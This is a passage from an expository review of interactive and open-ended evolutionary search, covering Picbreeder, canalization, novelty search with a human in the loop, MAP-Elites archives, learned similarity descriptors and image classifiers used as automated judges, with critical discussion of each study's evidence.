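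Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one idea in several disconnected places. The two sides of the skull are nearly mirror images, but the trained network computes them separately, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. It is entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. In the trained apple, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem, whereas the evolved apple has a weight that swings the stem without affecting the rest. They call this cleaner arrangement a *unified factored representation*.

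The pale column in the earlier toy network shows why this matters for breeding. A single Gaussian of x shades both sides of the column, so mutating its input weight changes the column's width but keeps it symmetric. Another network could draw exactly the same column with separate nodes for each side. A mutation to that network would usually change only one side, and most of the offspring would look like damaged columns.

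Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains the difference. Symmetry appeared in the Skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing in its objective favored finding the symmetry first.

### How Picbreeder's networks vary

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) had already studied this property in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*. They called it *canalization*, a term from biology meaning that mutations easily change an organism in some ways and rarely in others. For example, human leg length varies a lot from person to person, but one leg is rarely much longer than the other.

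They examined 13 Picbreeder networks by hand, moving each connection's weight gradually from −3 to 3 and labelling what changed in the picture. One image, *Spotlight Casting Shadow*, shows an object, its shadow and a spotlight. Some connections in its network changed only the object's size, some only the shadow and some only the spotlight. Others made the object and its shadow grow together, as they would if the object were casting the shadow.

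These controls can survive for many generations. One connection in the spotlight picture had changed the size and shape of a keyhole in an ancestor that looked like a doorknob, 61 generations earlier. Another 35 generations later, it changed the size and shape of a standing man. Huizinga and colleagues also found a crude face inside the network of one image, and that image's descendants reused it to produce many different faces.

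Users never see the networks, but Huizinga and colleagues suggest that they selected for canalization indirectly, by choosing interesting changes. Someone breeding the doorknob is more likely to keep a variant with a bigger keyhole than one in which a few pixels have changed or the whole picture has turned to noise. Over many generations, this favours networks that produce large but coherent changes. A pixel score, by contrast, rewards small local corrections, which favours networks that can change each part separately.

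### How strong the evidence is

Kumar and colleagues examined the striking contrast between the two Skulls with some care. They published every weight change, not just the ones they illustrate. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, in case the trained network had some order that didn't show up when single weights were changed, but the difference remained. Networks that used ReLU, a more standard activation function, showed the same disorder.

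Kumar and colleagues compared only three images and judged the networks mainly by looking at them. The two methods also differed in more than the target. Picbreeder grew small, sparse networks from simple beginnings, while gradient descent started from a dense network with random weights. The disorder could come from the dense wiring or the random start. Kumar and colleagues accept that nobody yet understands how much NEAT contributed. They cite Woolley and Stanley's oversized networks as a hint that the lack of a target mattered more, but those networks were oversized only for the simple images.

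Gradient descent was also trained on only one skull image. Nothing in that image shows that a jaw can open or an eye can close, whereas Picbreeder's users saw variants and chose among them at every step. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead the network to learn their common symmetry, but they leave this to later experiments.

Dean and Cheney offer slight evidence that a target need not prevent orderly variation. In one run that combined NEAT with gradient descent and used the Butterfly as its target, the best networks all drew a similar butterfly shape with different colours and wing patterns. This variation is between members of a population, which is not quite the same as variation between a single network's mutants, but a person could breed from it.

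Canalization in Picbreeder is better documented, but it isn't universal. In the *Dolphin*, most connections change the eye, snout, head and water together. The sample also favours successful images, because 12 of the 13 were those users had branched from most often. Huizinga and colleagues picked the spotlight picture because its parts were easy to tell apart. They also did the labelling themselves, though paid workers who didn't know the hypothesis gave similar labels for the one network they checked.

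Their statistics for the whole site are much weaker than the examples. They compared 9,585 networks with others that had grown to the same size by random mutation. Picbreeder's networks were more modular, meaning their connections fell more neatly into separate groups, but the typical difference was only 0.004 on a measure whose maximum is 1. The extra modularity of an image's network had a correlation of 0.026 with the number of published images that users bred directly from it. For hierarchy, meaning that a few nodes influence many others, the correlation was 0.037. With so many networks, correlations this small can be statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in how often users bred from an image.

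Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may also contain fractured entangled representations. One of their examples is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but correct answers alone don't show whether it learned a single way of adding or learned the animal case separately. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about language models as a hypothesis, and evidence from three small pictures can do little more than motivate it.

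A more direct test for image breeding would be to give one group of people the evolved Skull and another the trained copy, have each group breed from its image for the same number of generations, and compare what the groups choose to publish.

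## Letting the machine search between human choices

When a Picbreeder user presses Evolve, the next screen shows only direct offspring of the images they selected. A program could run many generations before showing the next screen, and so offer images that differ more from the selected ones, but it would need its own rule for choosing parents. Choosing them by likeness to a target worked badly for Picbreeder's images. Novelty search instead favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

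### How to score novelty

Somebody first has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze, and described each robot's behaviour by its final position. Two robots that end in the same corner by different routes therefore count as the same.

The program scores a new behaviour x by its *sparseness*, the mean distance to the k nearest earlier behaviours:

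ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ is the distance from x to the nearest earlier behaviour, d₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on.

Suppose the maze is one straight corridor, k is 2, and earlier robots stopped at 2, 3, 5 and 9. A new robot that stops at 4 is 1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, at 3 and 5, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at 14 has its nearest neighbours at 9 and 5, which are 5 and 9 away, so it scores the average, 7. If the program archives every behaviour that scores above 3, it archives only the stop at 14.

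That entry changes later scores. A robot that stops at 13 would have scored 6 before, but its nearest neighbours are now at 14 and 9, so it scores 2.5 and stays out of the archive. To keep scoring well, the search has to find robots that stop somewhere else.

The threshold controls only what the archive records. The program picks the highest scorers in the current population as parents, even if none is novel enough to archive. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot. At first it can score well by falling over in a new way, even if it falls sooner than before. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

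Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is faster than trying every network, because a huge number of different networks send the robot to the same place, which leaves far fewer behaviours to find. NEAT also starts with small networks, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. The argument works best where something like walls or gravity limits what a candidate can do. With few limits, novelty search can keep finding new but useless behaviours.

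### Novelty on request

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, put novelty search under a person's control. Their program shows twelve robots at a time and draws each one's path through the maze. The user selects the promising ones and presses one of three buttons:

- **Step** breeds a single new generation from them, as Picbreeder does.
- **Novelty** starts a short novelty search from them.
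- **Optimize** starts an ordinary search from them that rewards robots for ending up closer to the exit.

When the user presses Novelty, the program creates 250 variants of the selected robots in the background and breeds from the most novel. It compares the robots it creates with an archive that covers the whole session, including the robots from earlier Steps. Once it has enough new behaviours to fill the screen, it stops and shows them, most novel first. If the search takes too long or the user cancels it, the program returns the most novel robots it has found so far. Woolley (2012), in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, gives a limit of 500 evaluations per background search, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze.

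A Novelty run therefore ends when the screen is full, whether or not any of the robots is good at escaping. The programmers still set criteria for which robots to keep, by choosing to compare end points and setting the threshold. But a robot that ends up further from the exit can meet these criteria as easily as one that ends up closer.

Woolley and Stanley liken the returned robots to the published images on Picbreeder, since both give the user starting points they did not have to find themselves. But every published image had appealed to at least one person, while the robots only had to be different, so the user has to supply all the judgement.

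### Two mazes

Woolley and Stanley tried the program on two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. A search that rewards robots for getting near the exit tends to get stuck in these dead ends. Each robot has only six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the exit. It succeeds if it gets within five units of the exit in 400 time steps.

Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms and novelty search solved each maze five times, for a total of 30 runs per maze. Woolley and Stanley compared these runs with 30 runs of each of three automated searches. One used novelty alone, one rewarded closeness to the exit, and one rewarded progress along the correct path, which the researchers had marked with waypoints. They also had five people do six runs per maze without the Novelty button.

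The table gives averages per run, with the times from Woolley's dissertation. Hidden nodes are those between a network's inputs and outputs.

| Method | Medium maze: evaluations | Medium maze: seconds | Medium maze: hidden nodes | Hard maze: evaluations | Hard maze: seconds | Hard maze: hidden nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Novelty | 6,729 | 294 | 0.2 | 7,481 | 402 | 0.5 |
| People without Novelty | 12,741 | – | 1.0 | 24,447 | – | 1.2 |
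| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 835 | 3.2 | 33,320 | 1,396 | 3.3 |
| Reward along the correct path | 22,594 | 597 | 3.0 | 26,954 | 1,005 | 3.5 |
| Reward for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | 2,683 | 2.9 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded | – | – |

On the hard maze, people with the Novelty button needed less than a quarter of the evaluations that novelty search needed on its own. They also finished sooner, even though their time included looking at the screen. Their networks were much smaller than those the automated searches produced.

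They did this with only about 30 choices per run on the medium maze and 32 on the hard one. In a typical run on the hard maze, people used Novelty 19 times, Step 9 times and Optimize 4 times, making roughly one choice for every 234 robots the program tested. They tended to use Novelty early and Optimize at the end.

People without Novelty averaged 149 choices on the medium maze and 1,180 on the hard one. Woolley and Stanley did not report times for these runs because the runs were generally too long to finish in one sitting. This is probably the experiment's most important result for anyone worried about user fatigue.

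The saving in evaluations is less certain. Woolley and Stanley report p-values below 10⁻⁶ for the medium maze and 10⁻⁵ for the hard one. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally fast.) These values fit the comparisons with automated searches. But for people with and without Novelty, a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives much larger p-values, about 0.03 on the medium maze and 0.001 on the hard one. Even these treat the runs as independent, although each person did five or six per maze. The two groups also differed in more than the Novelty button, because Step made larger random changes for the group without it.

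### Did it help to see the maze?

Woolley and Stanley included the waypoints to answer the objection that users could see the walls and the exit, which gave them information the automated searches lacked. Although the waypoint search had the correct path built into its score, it did only about as well as novelty search on the medium maze and somewhat better on the hard one. On both mazes, people with Novelty needed less than a third as many evaluations as the waypoint search and at most half the time.

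Woolley and Stanley argue that the correct path through the maze differs from the correct path through the space of networks. One robot may get further than another but steer in a way that cannot be improved. A person might notice its needless loops and reject it, but a count of waypoints would not reveal them. The people without Novelty could also see the maze, yet on the hard maze they did not clearly need fewer evaluations than novelty search running without a person.

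This is a good answer to the claim that knowing the route explains everything, but seeing the maze surely helped. In the human-led runs, few robots ended in the main dead ends, and many stopped close together at important corners, where users were apparently looking for a robot that could make the turn. Waypoints give a program only part of what a person learns from looking at the maze. If Woolley and Stanley had shown people the robots' paths without the walls, they could have measured how much seeing the maze helped.

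The users' expertise also matters, because they knew what novelty search does and could guess when to switch to optimization. A newcomer might press the wrong button for a long time. Control over the method may also be valuable in itself. Bush and Sayama (2011), in *Hyperinteractive Evolutionary Computation*, let users decide when and how to apply each evolutionary operation, and found that these users had a better experience and produced higher-quality designs.

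A program could also make the switch without a person by running novelty search first and optimization afterwards. Woolley and Stanley did not test this. They note only that their results beat published results for programs that reward novelty and closeness to the goal at the same time.

Their earlier paper, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, makes a more practical case for involving people. Researchers already use their judgement when they write the score for an automated search, and they may spend a long time guessing which intermediate steps to reward. Spending ten minutes choosing robots could be a better use of their time. That seems reasonable for a single maze, but once a score works, researchers can use it in a thousand searches without watching any of them.

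### Everyone knew where the exit was

The larger problem is that the maze had a known exit. The Novelty runs had no success test, but the session ended when a robot reached the exit, users had the exit in mind when they picked robots, and Optimize rewarded robots for approaching it. The experiment therefore shows that people can speed up a search towards a goal, but not that they find things nobody was looking for, as the user who bred a car from an alien face did.

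Woolley's dissertation adds a harder task, in which a simulated octopus arm has to touch six targets. A person can see the targets but not how the arm should move to reach them. With all three buttons, the user solved the task in an average of 3,165 evaluations over 20 runs, compared with 8,860 for a search that rewarded the arm for approaching the targets. Novelty search alone did not reliably solve it.

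Novelty search failed on its own, even though the user relied on the same measure of novelty in nearly half of about 29 choices per run. The measure described each arm by 18 numbers, three for each target, so arms could differ in an enormous number of ways, and a long search could wander through these indefinitely. A short search starts from arms that a person has just picked and stops before it gets far from them. Limiting the length of each search can therefore make it more useful and reduce the computation it needs.

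Woolley was the only user in this experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how other people would do. The networks were slightly larger than those from the automated search (21.8 connections versus 18.3), which suggests that human guidance does not always produce simpler networks. Watching twelve candidate arms one at a time took ten minutes, so Woolley drew the path of each arm's tip over its animation to make promising ones easier to spot.

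Woolley acknowledged that both tasks had "clear and definite objectives", but hoped that the method would eventually lead to surprising behaviours in domains without them.

### Searching without an exit

Later programs have moved some way in this direction, mostly with simulations that form patterns. In one of these, Lenia, simple local rules produce shapes that look alive. Several projects automate the search for such shapes. One of them, *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (2024), credits interactive evolution with first revealing how varied the shapes are.

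*Hierarchically-Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) describes a program that looks for varied patterns and sorts them into groups as it goes. The user occasionally rates the groups, and the program then explores the preferred ones more. Etcheverry and colleagues report that the program adapts to a user's preferences with "a very small amount of user feedback". Nobody has to specify a pattern in advance, so a user can come to prefer a kind they had never seen before the run.

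Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025), in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, object that updating the groups takes a lot of computing, which slows the program's response to the user. In their program, the user instead sets explicit limits, such as how much of the picture a pattern should fill. The program repeatedly picks a random combination of measured features, finds the stored pattern closest to it, and mutates that pattern's settings. Half the time it searches only the stored patterns within the user's limits; otherwise it searches all of them. If the user changes the limits, the program relabels the stored patterns and continues.

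Morel and colleagues tested this with a rule that patterns should fill between 60% and 70% of the picture. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, 13.7% of the new patterns met the rule, compared with 5.6% for the same search without steering and 0.7% for random settings. In Lenia, the figures were 19.5%, 11.0% and 8.3%. Steering hardly reduced the overall variety of patterns. But when the program started only from patterns within the limits, it found much less variety outside them. A user who changed their mind would then have had few other patterns to choose from, as would a Picbreeder user if the site had kept only faces.

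No people took part in this test, and the limits never changed, so it did not show whether users benefit from the reserve. Limits also suit only preferences that a user can put into numbers, and it would be hard to write one for "looks a bit like a car". Morel and colleagues suggest that users could label examples instead.

Other programs search between choices by predicting what the user wants. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes earlier work in which a model of the designer's taste scores candidates until the designer's next choice. This saves the designer effort but gives them less immediate control, and the model may give the latest choice too much or too little weight. This approach also seems less likely than novelty search to offer something the designer would like but has never chosen.

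The timing of human choices can also be planned in advance. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), an engineer decides beforehand how many times to intervene. The program runs a third of its generations before the first intervention and a sixth after the last. With 300 generations, the engineer would see nothing for the first 100, make choices at regular intervals over the next 150, and leave the last 50 to the program. This is convenient for designing software to known requirements, but in a search without a target, a third of the generations is a long time to wait before anyone can point out something interesting.

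Without an exit to reach, researchers also need another way to judge the results. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), people evolved images together, and participants then compared the results with random images like those in the first generation. They preferred the evolved images 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The gain is modest and measures how attractive the images were, not whether they were useful stepping stones.

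Woolley's dissertation includes a mock-up of a closer test, a Picbreeder screen showing the results of a Novelty button. One panel shows ordinary offspring of the Skull, which all look much like it, and another shows the more varied images that a short novelty search might return. Whoever built this would have to decide how to measure the difference between two pictures. In a maze, the distance between two end points is an obvious choice, but comparing pictures pixel by pixel would count every new patch of television static as novel, because no two patches match.

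## Building an archive that a person can choose from

Quality diversity limits television static by sorting pictures into kinds and keeping only the best of each kind. Patches of static all have a lot of fine detail and no symmetry, so a program that sorts pictures by detail and symmetry puts them in the same group and keeps at most one.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known algorithm of this family, MAP-Elites. Before the run, somebody chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few *behaviour descriptors*, the measured features by which the program decides that two candidates are of different kinds. For a robot, these could be height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid, with one cell for each combination of ranges. The program then does the following:

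1. It creates some random candidates, measures their descriptors and scores, and puts each one in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the highest score.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there, by mutation, crossover or both.
3. It measures the copy and finds its cell. The copy stays if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant, which the program then discards.
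4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget of time or computing runs out, and returns the whole grid.

A slow, heavy robot is as likely to become a parent as a fast, light one, because candidates compete only within their own cell. Mouret and Clune tested this on simulated soft robots made of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. Earlier researchers had tried many settings to encourage the use of bone, but the evolved robots rarely contained it. Mouret and Clune made the percentage of bone one descriptor and body size the other. A single run then produced a smooth range of two-legged robots, from a fast one that looked like a rabbit to a slow one like a turtle with a massive shell, which a search for speed alone would have discarded.

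The grid also stores stepping stones. In an experiment with small neural networks, most of the final candidates had parents from nearby cells. But when Mouret and Clune traced four of them back to the start, they found that the lineages had crossed many distant parts of the grid. This is not much evidence, since it covers only four lineages and they describe their data as preliminary, but it fits what happened on Picbreeder.

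The soft-robot grid had 128 by 128 cells, so the program had to spread its budget over as many as 16,384 kinds of robot, which left less for improving each one. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms reached far fewer cells, but came closer to the best known robot in the cells they did reach.

### What the descriptors leave out

Suppose a program has found four pictures and some formula has scored them: an alien face (8), a butterfly (6), a car seen from the side (5) and a patch of static (1). If the descriptors are symmetry and detail, the grid looks like this:

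| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | Alien face (replaces the butterfly) | empty |
| **Not symmetric** | Car | Static |

If the first descriptor is instead the number of round shapes, the same pictures give a different archive:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Two round shapes** | Alien face (replaces the car) | empty |
| **No round shapes** | Butterfly | Static |

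The static survives in both archives despite its low score, because no other picture competes for its cell. If a mutation turns the face into an intricate mask that scores 3, the mask fills the empty cell even though it scores lower than its parent. The butterfly is missing from the first archive and the car from the second, and a person choosing from either one wouldn't know that a picture was missing. A longer run wouldn't make room for both, because each cell holds only one picture.

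A Picbreeder user could notice halfway through a session that a face's eyes looked like wheels, and become interested in wheels. MAP-Elites, by contrast, cannot add a descriptor during a run. Mouret and Clune concede that, without new types of cells, MAP-Elites "cannot exhibit open-ended evolution". A run may therefore have no target and still depend on criteria chosen beforehand.

### Reducing the archive to a few prototypes

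Even in a good archive, having thousands of designs can make it harder for an engineer to pick out the interesting ones, as Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2018) point out in *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*. Their program groups similar designs into classes and shows one prototype per class.

Hagg and colleagues tested their approach on cross-sections of aircraft wings, each described by ten numbers. t-SNE places the designs on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, and the clustering algorithm DBSCAN finds dense clusters on it. The prototype for each cluster is its *medoid*, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. They use a medoid rather than an average because averaging several good designs can produce a bad or even impossible one. When the engineer picks a prototype, all the members of its cluster become starting points for the next run.

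The wing archive had 625 cells, but the program found only about ten classes on average. One possible reason, given by Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, is that the best candidates of different kinds often have similar genotypes. Designs spread across a grid of visible features may therefore occupy only a small part of the space of possible designs.

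The number of classes, ten in this case, also depends on the method. Other ways of drawing the map, or clustering without one, gave between four and seven. Hagg and colleagues sensibly preferred t-SNE because it separated the classes most cleanly, but a person still sees only one design from each class. DBSCAN normally treats isolated points as noise, so the strangest designs, which might be the most valuable stepping stones, may get no prototype.

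In the test, the researchers used a rule to select the five largest classes and continued the search separately from each. The new wings resembled the selected prototype more than wings from an unrestricted search did, and they performed about as well. Some ended up near unselected classes, because a search can leave the region where it starts.

### Penalising drift from a choice

Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, tried to keep the search near the user's choice by changing the score. The user divides the archive into selected and rejected designs. The program then measures how far each new candidate is from the nearest selected design, a, and from the nearest rejected one, b. Its *drift* is

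d = a / (a + b)

Drift is 0 for a copy of a selected design and 1 for a copy of a rejected one. The program lowers the original score f according to the drift and a penalty weight w:

f′ = f · (1 − w · d)

Suppose a candidate is at distance 1 from the selected set and 3 from the rejected set. Its drift is 0.25. With a penalty weight of 0.8, a score of 10 becomes 10 · (1 − 0.2) = 8. If the candidate were halfway between the two sets, its score would drop from 10 to 6.

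Hagg and colleagues needed much larger weights in practice. The best weight was 10 in one task and 200 in the other. With a weight of 10, the candidate in the example would score −15 and lose its cell to almost any candidate closer to the selection. It could still enter an empty cell, because the researchers thought an unwanted design was better than none.

The test used a maze with three identical exits from its inner ring. A fixed rule, rather than a person, selected every candidate that left by one chosen exit, and the search then continued. In one task the candidates were paths, each encoded as seven points, and in the other they were neural networks that steered a robot. The table gives the median share of candidates that used each type of exit.

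| Method | Paths: chosen exit | Paths: wrong exit | Robots: chosen exit | Robots: wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| Start from selected candidates | 65% | 18% | 44% | 52% |
| Penalise drift | 58% | 39% | 60% | 39% |
| Both | 72% | 7% | 60% | 36% |

Using both methods worked well for paths, where a small change to the points makes a small change to the route. Starting from selected robots helped much less, because a small change to a robot's network can make the robot leave by a different exit. The penalty has the same weakness because it compares genotypes.

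The simulated user was unusually easy to follow because it made one decision, made no mistakes and had a fixed preference. The formula was also right to treat everything that user had not selected as a place to avoid. A person who selects one picture out of fifteen may like several of the others, or may not have looked at them closely, but the formula would still treat all fourteen as places to avoid.

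### Moving a window across the archive

*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* describes a program that keeps an archive of apartment floor plans but no list of rejected designs. The archive is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which sorts plans by how compact the rooms are and how close the walls come to right angles. The user sees four plans from a window of 9 by 9 cells, about 2% of the grid. When the user picks one, the window centers on it, and the program breeds from 10,000 parents inside the window before showing four more plans. Offspring can land anywhere in the grid, so the archive can still grow outside the window.

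The researchers compared six ways of choosing the four plans. Taking one from near each corner gave the most varied choices. Grouping the plans in the window into four clusters and showing the medoid of each gave higher-scoring but less varied plans.

Twelve artificial users then made ten selections each, which the researchers considered a realistic limit before a person gets tired. In all twelve cases, the plans in the corner method's archive suited the user's taste better on average than those from ordinary MAP-Elites, but the archive filled fewer cells. The test somewhat favored the window, because every artificial user's taste depended on the same two features as the grid. For a person who cared about something else, such as the view from the kitchen, the grid would have had no axis to move the window along.

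One artificial user selected for compact rooms five times and then selected for the opposite. After about five more selections, the archive fit the new preference roughly as well as an unguided archive did. A person who tires after ten selections would spend half the session on this adjustment.

Windows, penalties and prototypes all save effort by treating the last choice as a guide to the next. This helps an engineer gradually working out what a wing should look like, but it is riskier in open-ended search. Someone selecting for alien faces ended up with a car because variants that looked less like faces still appeared on the screen. A strong penalty for drift would probably have removed many of those variants.

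A program can show only a few designs at a time while keeping a wide archive in storage. It can fill most of the screen with relatives of the user's last choice and reserve a few places for designs from distant parts of the archive, much like the random images on Picbreeder's front page. This takes some extra computing, since part of the search has to continue in areas the user has shown no interest in, but it gives users other designs to choose from if they change their minds.

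### Learning which differences people notice

All these programs still need someone to choose the descriptors. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, instead learn them from people's judgements of similarity. The program presents three designs and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. It then adjusts its measure of distance, D, to agree with the answer. If the person picks the second, the program tries to reduce

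loss = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

Here m is the margin by which the third design should be further from the first than the second is. Suppose m is 1, and the second and third designs are at distances 2 and 2.5 from the first. The loss is 0.5, so the program changes its measure. The loss is 0 once the third design is at least 1 further away than the second. The dimensions of the resulting space become the descriptors of a MAP-Elites grid. The program asks more questions as the search progresses, because a measure learned from poor, random designs may not fit the better ones it finds later.

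Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, for which the correct descriptors are known to be the position of the arm's tip. They combined the quality and variety of the solutions into one score out of 100. The method scored 72.5, compared with 74.8 for a search that used the correct descriptors. A version that learned the measure only once, at the start, scored 54.5, and the best method without feedback scored 53.0.

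Those scores count every solution found during the search. The solutions left in the final archive scored only 56.4, because the learned grid had discarded many that the correct grid would have kept. In a second test, with a robot in a maze, the score fell from 42.0 to 22.5. A program that gives a person only its final archive would lose much of the benefit, so it should probably save discarded candidates too. The answers in both tests came from a formula, which is more consistent than a person.

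In a third test, the method searched for varied images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. An AI model trained on human similarity judgements answered the program's questions, but fifty human raters judged the results. They compared the varied set with randomly generated images that a program had picked for matching the prompt. They preferred the varied set 58.4% of the time and the other set 31.9%, and found the varied set more diverse 66.7% of the time. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar method that also learns a descriptor from people's answers and uses it in MAP-Elites.

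Learning from similarity improves on comparing pixels because it can ignore the differences between two patches of static. But it only captures what people can see. The evolved Skull and the copy trained by gradient descent would fall in the same cell of the archive, although only the evolved one has orderly offspring.

A user can also state which differences matter. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), people named the attributes that should vary across a set of generated images. The images scored 0.65 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.45 when people could only rewrite the prompt, with about the same number of attempts. Naming attributes is quicker than answering dozens of questions about similarity, but it works only for differences the user has already thought of.

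### How many options people can use

Design advice on this is sound but vague. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering diverse options, avoiding too many, and learning from what people select. In *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support* (2025), a small study of image generation, participants liked getting images in batches, and two wanted more than four at a time.

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to choose the best AI-generated drone for a job from 2, 8 or 16 options. Accuracy fell as the number of options rose, and they recommend limiting how many options people see at once. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from overload, because each number of options came with a different job, and the chance of guessing correctly fell from 1 in 2 with two drones to 1 in 16 with sixteen.

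The students chose most accurately when they saw performance figures without pictures. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had used those figures to calculate which drone was best. The effect of the pictures is more relevant to an archive. When students could see the drones, they chose more conventional, symmetrical ones. Even if a program finds an unusual design and shows it to people, they may pass over it because it looks wrong.

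Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which one they liked most. When the posters ranged from very plain to very busy, people chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with 34% when the posters were similar. Random choice would give 25%. Chen and Jiao conclude that showing more variety may not make people's choices more varied.

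The comparison between the two kinds of set is weak evidence. The similar sets contained four posters from the middle of the range, but the researchers counted only two, so choices may have been split among near-identical posters. The 56% is stronger evidence, although very plain and very busy posters may be less attractive. Chen and Jiao suggest showing smaller groups one after another, but they did not test this. Taking designs from the corners of a window might also help, because it leaves no middle option.

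None of these studies establishes the best number of options to show at once. To find it, researchers would have to show people the same archive in batches of different sizes, let them continue from their choices, and compare what they finally made.

### Do archives change what people make?

In *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring this. They released a tool in which people and an evolutionary algorithm together design a simple car to travel as far as possible. Users could edit cars themselves or open lists of suggestions. Three lists came from MAP-Elites archives, and a fourth, the control, contained random picks from all the cars tested so far.

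In half of the 808 recorded sessions, people only watched the algorithm work. They used the archive lists in 14%. Among people who did more than watch, those who looked at suggestions improved their best car by 373% on average, compared with 197% for those who didn't. They also stayed longer, about 23 minutes compared with 9. Users chose whether to open the lists, so some of the difference is probably because keen users did more of everything.

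Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the archives helped more than the random picks. In a follow-up with 12 engineering students, all nine who used any suggestions took more from the archive than from the random list. But when asked to compare them, four students favoured the archive, five favoured the random list and three had mixed views. Those who liked the random list tended to be exploring, and one deliberately picked poor cars to get new ideas. Walton and colleagues think a combination of the two lists works best. That makes sense, because an archive of the best car of each kind leaves out the failures, which people can also learn from. A few students complained that the lists changed too often, which would be less of a problem if a run finished before anyone had to choose.

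The best time to offer variety may also depend on the person. In *Towards Human-AI Synergy in UI Design* (2024), mainly the less experienced designers (4 of 15) liked getting several finished versions of a screen layout. Experienced designers wanted variety early, while they were still working out ideas, and thought alternatives at the end could disrupt the team's work. An archive of rough starting points might suit them better than one of polished results.

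Pictures and toy cars are also unusually quick to judge. *EvoMaestro* (2026) presents an interface for steering a search in which a language model evolves computer programs. In its user study, 12 participants each had two 25-minute task sessions and spent the first 15 minutes of each session making sense of what the search had produced, for example by finding promising programs and describing their strategies. If looking through one archive takes that long, a person can make only a few choices in a day, and letting an AI model make some of them becomes tempting.

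## Replacing the human chooser with an AI model

A person may tire after ten selections, but an AI model can continue. It can also recognize objects such as faces and cars, which a pixel score can't. Researchers have used AI models to make the selections for about a decade, starting when the models could do little more than label photographs.

### Image classifiers as judges

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune built a program called an Innovation Engine to automate the work of Picbreeder's users. Lehman, Risi and Clune explain in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (2016) that the program ran MAP-Elites on CPPN images, with one cell for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on ImageNet rated its confidence that an image belonged in each category, and the program kept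 the highest-rated image for each one. One image could win several cells, so a mutated image of a basketball might become the best image of a bubble.

Some of the results looked like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts, as Cully and Demiris note in *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018), and the work won an award at a competitive university art show. Lehman and colleagues then evolved three-dimensional objects in the same way. They showed the classifier six views of each object and multiplied the six confidence scores. An object that scores 0.9 in every view gets 0.53, but changing one of those scores to 0.1 cuts the total to 0.06, so an object had to look right from every side. In a user study, people found it easier to recognise the objects that the classifier had scored higher.

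The Innovation Engine's inventors already knew that a classifier could be confident about images that people wouldn't recognize. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a search with the same algorithm, encoding and 1,000 categories. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across categories was 88%, about what the classifier gave real photographs, and many images scored above 99.99%. Yet people who didn't know the intended category would not have guessed it. The search had produced only the features that separate one category from the others. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, but neither showed the whole object.

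Nguyen and colleagues also gave the classifier some images bred by Picbreeder users, and its top label was often related to the name the user had chosen. So the classifier agreed with people fairly well about pictures people had selected, but badly about pictures a search had selected because the classifier was highly confident about them. Testing a model on ordinary examples therefore does little to predict how well it will perform when it guides thousands of generations of selection.

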